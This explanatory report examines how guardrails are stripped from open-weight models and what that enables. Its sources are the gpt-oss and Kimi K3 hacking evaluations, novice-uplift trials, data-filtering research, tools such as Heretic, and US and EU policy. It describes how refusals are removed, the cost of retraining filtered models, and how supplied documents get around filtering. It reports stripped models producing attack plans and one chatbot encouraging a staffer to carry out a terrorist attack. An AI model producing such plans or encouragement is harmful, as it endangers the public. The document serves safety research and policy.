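The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but often by a small margin. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public.

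OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the retrained model below "High" capability in both areas. For biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

These comparisons probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the researchers didn't give rival open-weight models the same extra training. They may also understate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, because the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

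Retraining achieved much less for hacking, even with expert work and a large budget. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training it on hacking puzzles improved its score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error, and it remained below o3. No version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

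### What outsiders questioned

No outside group repeated the experiment. OpenAI said the training required too many resources, so it invited outsiders to review its methods and results instead. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them.

METR considered six of the 17 urgent and was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders could therefore check how well OpenAI had tested the model, but not how close the model came to the threshold. It may have been fairly close, since METR describes o3, the main point of comparison, as near the "High" threshold.

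The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but it says its conclusions didn't change.

OpenAI also treated organisations with more resources than its imagined attacker as outside the scope of the study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. This could matter a lot to people with few skills, because they could download the start-up's model and strip its guardrails with a tool like Heretic. They would then have a model with both the extra ability and the willingness to use it, without having done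 any of the difficult work.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

A year after gpt-oss, open-weight models were much better at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. They tested the model on the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.

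Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits. The assessors gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached that outcome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 attempted all of this despite its safeguards, so the assessment mostly measures ability. It also measures some of the follow-through, because the model carried out the steps itself instead of explaining them to a person.

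The assessors gave the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. The network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, given that initial access.

A weaker model that complies can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses. The most reliable closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, but the assessors had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. Suppose a closed model succeeds 65% of the time when it complies, and its safeguards let through 10% of attempts. The attacker then succeeds 6.5% of the time, less than Kimi K3's 10%. The closed model is the better choice only if more than about 15% of attempts get past its safeguards.

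The 10% figure is very rough, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%. The assessors called their results preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

### Novices in a laboratory

Follow-through is harder to measure when people have to do the work themselves. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no instructions for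 the tasks or equipment.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

The AI models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

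Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with no effect or some harm. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which is another reason for some caution.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference just missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A difference in completed sequences might have appeared if participants had been given another two months.

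The models caused some of the failures, and users probably caused others. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals for one task, the models often suggested the wrong ones, and a novice can't easily recognise such mistakes. But much of the work depends on manual technique, which is difficult to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

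### Guardrails in the trial and the age of its models

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers place around a model. Hong and colleagues don't mention anyone removing the models' trained tendency to refuse, so it was probably still there. It may have had little effect, since the tasks were harmless and a request for help growing cells looks like ordinary biology. The trial compared AI help with no AI help, so it can't show what removing guardrails adds.

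The study's models are also old. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months on general measures, so the best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are probably stronger than anything the participants used. People have also had more practice with AI since then. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

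The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain materials, hide what they were doing or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker could therefore be much less likely to follow through than the trial suggests, even with a better model.

### Good answers and better plans

A larger and more recent study looked at planning instead of laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon. They had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some using the internet alone and others with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

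The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans improved by this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instruction expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, slightly more than in the radiological ones.

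A model can therefore give excellent answers without making its users' plans much better. The users may have misunderstood the answers, or the internet group may have found equally good information. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only expert guesses about what would work.

Gupta and colleagues also list an earlier study of 57 novices who did biology tasks on a screen. It found a 4.16-fold gain from AI help, far more than the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a model helps much less with hands-on work.

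### Has anyone compared people using stripped and original models?

As of July 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either a stripped open-weight model or the original and compared what they achieved. The studies of stripped models measure what the models produce, and the large trials with people compare help from AI with help from the internet.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) came closest to such an experiment with an open-weight model. Hackathon participants put the same openly malicious questions about a dangerous virus to Llama 2 and to a version with its guardrails removed. The original usually refused, while the modified version gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. But every participant used both models, so the exercise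 compared the models' answers, not groups of people. The openly malicious wording also made the original's guardrails most likely to work.

Gupta and colleagues list a more similar trial of a closed model, which Anthropic ran in 2024. Its three groups included one with the ordinary Claude 3 and one with a "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual refusals. The trial found no significant uplift. But Claude 3 is much weaker than current models, so the result is a poor guide to how much uplift a strong open-weight model would give today with its guardrails removed.

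Amazon's study hints that safeguards can matter. After the company trained its model against the radiological problem and updated its filters, a repeat test no longer found material uplift. But the test covered both changes together, and someone who has a model's weights can run it without the filters.

A proper trial would need three groups: one using the internet, one using the original model, and one using the model with its guardrails removed. People using the original model should be free to lie about their reasons, as real misusers do.

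Such a trial would also have to be large if few people succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%, it would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the laboratory trial. With an easier task, where 40% of people succeeded with the original model and 60% with the stripped one, about 95 people per group would be enough. Writing scam letters for volunteers to judge would suit this kind of trial, because it is cheap, fairly safe and closer to what most criminals want to do than building a virus is.

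## Attempts to make guardrail removal harder

Removal tools make a model more likely to help with harmful requests, but they don't make it more capable. So developers have tried to train refusals that are harder to remove and to limit how much dangerous knowledge the model has. Limiting knowledge has worked better so far, although someone with enough expertise or the right documents can still get around it.

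### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the information, so anyone who removes the refusals can get it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing knowledge after a model has learned it is plausible only when people use the model through an interface that its developer monitors. People who download a model don't use such an interface.

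Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data before training starts, which they call data filtering. Abliteration can't restore knowledge the model never had. In the earlier formula, filtering lowers the model's ability but doesn't change its willingness. If filtering cut the share of a stripped model's answers that work from 50% to 5%, a user who can act on one working answer in ten would succeed 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, and running Heretic again wouldn't raise that rate.

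### What *Deep Ignorance* filtered

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in detail. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all of the data. For the others, they tried to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

A program first searched every document for terms that are common in papers on such subjects, and flagged those that contained enough of them. More than 90% of the documents were not flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that uses better material. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that looked like ordinary biology, so that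 stage lost only about 5%. The reviewing model used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to making a weapon, and didn't test whether the models could help to make one. Some questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

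On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On ordinary multiple choice, they did somewhat better than chance but still worse than the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on standard tests of knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning. This result applies to subjects outside biology, so the filtered model might still serve a virology student poorly. The researchers also warn that discarding so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

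### How much retraining the models withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 24,500 documents on the filtered subjects, going through the collection twice. This took 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. People had undone earlier protections within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had learned something but still scored well below the unfiltered model.

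Filtering also continued to work after harmless retraining. A company that adapts a model to its own documents can accidentally weaken the model's protections. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered ones didn't regain any of the missing biology knowledge. Circuit breaking, a rival protection that uses extra training to scramble how a model processes dangerous text, quickly stopped working.

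Teaching the model falsehoods was less successful. The researchers had another AI model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the altered documents often raised the model's scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it guess.

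The filtered model acquired some of the filtered-out knowledge during the attack, so the University of Oxford (2025) went too far in announcing that it had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms.

### What an attacker now needs

The need for computing power hardly protects a model of this size. The attack took 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, or 34 card-hours, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rent of $4 an hour per card. Heretic takes about 45 minutes on one consumer card for a slightly larger model. Filtering therefore multiplies the card-hours by at least 45, but the cost rises only from almost nothing to an amount that most people could afford. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so attacking a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,400, which might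 deter a curious teenager but not a funded group.

The expertise is a bigger obstacle. Someone using Heretic doesn't need to know any biology or understand how the tool works, but someone who wants to put missing knowledge back has to know how to fine-tune a model and find good material to train it on. O'Brien and colleagues think the material could become the main bottleneck. The test questions and documents they used come from a project that cost over $200,000, and they suggest that a comparable collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help. This is a loose estimate, partly because the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions. But novices who can't tell whether a model's chemistry is right would also have difficulty judging the training documents.

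Filtering therefore restores much of the skill barrier that Heretic removed, at least for subjects where the knowledge is specialised and fairly rare. The barrier applies mainly to the person who modifies the model, because if one expert retrains a filtered model and publishes it, everyone else only has to download it, as with stripped models. This seems less likely to happen than with stripped models, since thousands of hobbyists enjoy removing refusals, many of them for role-play, but very few would pay for a library of virology papers to retrain a model.

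All of these results come from testing small models, much less capable than the best open-weight ones, on quiz questions. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a better attack than theirs may exist.

### When the user supplies the information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Filtered models did well when they saw the relevant summary along with the question. Circuit breaking mostly prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

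In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness was limited, since a person who can find the right document can read it. O'Brien has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he calls filtering alone "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that the study was too optimistic. He says he was thinking of chatbots as they were in the summer of 2025. He already knows how to code, but he now gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

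His revised view is more convincing. Carrying out what a paper describes is very different from reading it, and a model can help with the work even if it has only just learned the facts. If the model can search the web, the user doesn't have to find the paper either. The weakness therefore grows as models get better at doing work, whatever their developers leave out of the training data.

A reader who commented on O'Brien's page raised a related problem, that a clever model might work out the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and physics. Nobody can rule this out for future models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and found that removing viral proteins from the training data hurt the larger models more than the smaller ones. This is only weak evidence against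 the objection, because these models don't reason the way a chatbot does.

### Are filtered models naive?

Kawin Ethayarajh objected, in the report that The Irish Times carried, that a filtered model could be too "naive" to notice malicious use and wouldn't necessarily be well behaved. Nobody seems to have answered him directly, but O'Brien and colleagues had discussed much the same problem nine months earlier. Two other teams had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a few documents, but works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, which don't depend on specific facts.

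If they are right, Ethayarajh's point is correct but is only a weak objection to filtering out weapons knowledge. Such filtering aims to make the model ignorant, and its compliance doesn't matter if it has nothing useful to say. Naivety is a real drawback in a hosted chatbot, which might help with an innocent-looking part of a plan because it doesn't recognise the rest. It matters much less in an open-weight model, because someone who strips out the guardrails removes the refusal that recognising the danger would have led to.

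### Filtering beyond small models

Later work suggests that developers can do better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge while training models on filtered data. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they would have needed after filtering alone. This could matter a lot for rare subjects, where that much text may not exist. However, medicine was a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and the models were tiny.

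Moonshot AI has tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models. It removed material related to hacking from the model's training but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. No outsider has verified these figures.

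The reduction is modest. The filtered model fails about twice as often, but it still succeeds four times in five and outperforms its predecessor, so attackers gain by upgrading. Hacking is probably harder to filter than virology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Finding a bug to fix it, for example, is also much of the work of exploiting it. But few people have the hardware to retrain a model with around three trillion parameters, so whatever ability Moonshot AI removed should be expensive to restore.

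### Refusals that resist removal

Developers have had less success making the refusals themselves more durable. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences against malicious fine-tuning are fragile. Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

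A developer therefore shouldn't assume that this year's safety training will withstand these tools just because it is newer. People can also keep improving the removal software after a model is released, while the model's refusals stay the same.

### Testing removal before release

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism proposes that anyone planning to release the weights of a leading model should first try to remove its guardrails and publish the test results. If the guardrails can be removed and the model is highly capable, he thinks it may be right to control the release or not release the model at all. He says he knows of no major open-weight release that has come with such a test.

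OpenAI ran a test similar to the one Hadley wants, and arguably more demanding, when it trained away gpt-oss's refusals and published what the model could then do. That test remains an exception, but Hadley is right that other developers could do something similar fairly cheaply. He thinks a competent team could settle the question for a new model in a few weeks.

The proposal's weak point is that, after Alice's tests of Heretic, people already assume a model's guardrails can be removed. A developer who reported only that would tell them nothing new. The useful information is how capable the model is without its guardrails. If nearly every model can be stripped, Hadley's rule amounts to holding back any open-weight model that is too capable, which leaves the developer to decide what "too capable" means. As METR complained, OpenAI never shared its own threshold.

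A published test would still be useful because it would stop companies from citing a high refusal rate as evidence that an open-weight model is safe, and would give governments and businesses a figure for comparing models. Hadley also wants companies that run models for others to check customers who make large-scale use of models whose guardrails have been removed, which would cover services like Abliteration AI's.

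### What the hosting sites allow

Hugging Face bans some kinds of content, but it openly lists models whose guardrails have been removed, so in practice it doesn't treat that removal as a reason to take a model down. A policy of taking down such models would also have to cover repackaged copies, since deleting only the originals achieves little.

GitHub allows code like Heretic on the grounds that it is educational and a net benefit to security. This reasoning is strongest for exploits, because software makers can patch the flaws. Nobody can patch a model that has already been downloaded, so Heretic benefits security only if developers run such tools on their own models before release. Few developers have published evidence that they do.

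### The case against restriction

Open-weight models are valuable, and most people who worry about the removal of their guardrails acknowledge this. O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, research and a wider spread of power among the benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways that no company permits with a closed one. Hadley adds lower cost, privacy and national independence. A hospital can use an open-weight model while keeping patient records on its own machines, and a country that will never build a leading AI company can still run a capable model under its own laws. Moonshot AI argues that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at.

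Restricting the tools would have far fewer downsides than restricting the models, but it might not achieve much. Heretic's licence lets anyone copy the tool, so it could move to another site, as many stripped models have. Anyone who already has it would lose only updates.

This argument is weaker for beginners. Someone who has heard of Heretic but doesn't know where to look could give up if the obvious page disappeared. Some booter customers apparently gave up for about three months after HackForums closed its booter section. Removing Heretic from GitHub might deter some casual users for a while, but it would also inconvenience researchers and hobbyists, who seem to be most of the people who use it openly.

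### Demonstrations in Congress

American lawmakers have seen models with their guardrails removed at least twice. In research that NCITE gave to reporters at its workshop on 22 April 2026, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a national celebration in Washington, while an abliterated model produced a plan. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces Politico's account of the session. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

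The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September to show the models to all of Congress. NCITE (2026) describes a congressional staffer who got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and then asked whether to carry it out, to which the chatbot replied, "Yes, you should."

Several lawmakers learned from the demonstrations that such models exist. But the demonstrations are weak evidence of danger, because a fast answer isn't necessarily a good one and nobody reported checking the plans. One congressman was struck that the models would give instructions for making a nuclear bomb, but the hard part is getting the material, which no chatbot can supply. The staffer's exchange is more worrying, because encouragement can do harm even when the instructions are useless.

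### The June order and the bills

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking leading AI developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. Agencies get up to 30 days for the tests, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Testing before release is especially useful for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterward. But participation is voluntary, and because the tests concern hacking, a developer could take part without anyone checking how the model handles a request about explosives or how easily its guardrails can be removed.

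The draft bill that CNA reports on would stop American states from requiring tests before release, so no state could make Hadley's proposal compulsory. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that senators were negotiating in September. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. The power to block a release could matter a great deal for open-weight models, provided officials judged the model as it would be without its guardrails.

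Other bills are less suited to open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. No developer can do that to a copy on someone else's computer. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by requiring companies to get government permission to develop or distribute certain advanced models. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee when that article appeared.

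The bill closest to NCITE's concerns, U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), would only require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist organisations use generative AI. The House passed it in November 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB1736* lists it as pending in a Senate committee. The assessments would be sensible, since no one knows much about extremists' use of stripped models.

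### European duties and the tools themselves

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In that case, they must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks they find.

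A person who modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is substantial. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that, so someone who uses Heretic to remove a model's guardrails would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Computing power is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a change makes a model, though the threshold makes sense for a law firm that adapts a model to its contracts.

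As of December 2026, nobody in Congress appears to have introduced a bill aimed at guardrail removal tools. The Indian Express reports that China has drafted export controls on AI technology for generating malware, but these concern what a system produces, not the removal of its refusals. Britain has come closer by making it an offence to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material, but the offence covers only modifications made for that purpose.

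A law against the tools in general would be hard to write. Companies adapt models to their own work with the same software that trains refusals away, and researchers edit models' weights for many harmless reasons. Lawmakers could target programs designed mainly to remove refusals, which would cover Heretic as it is now. Its developers could then describe it as a research tool for editing models, which would be partly true because version 2.0 has other uses too.
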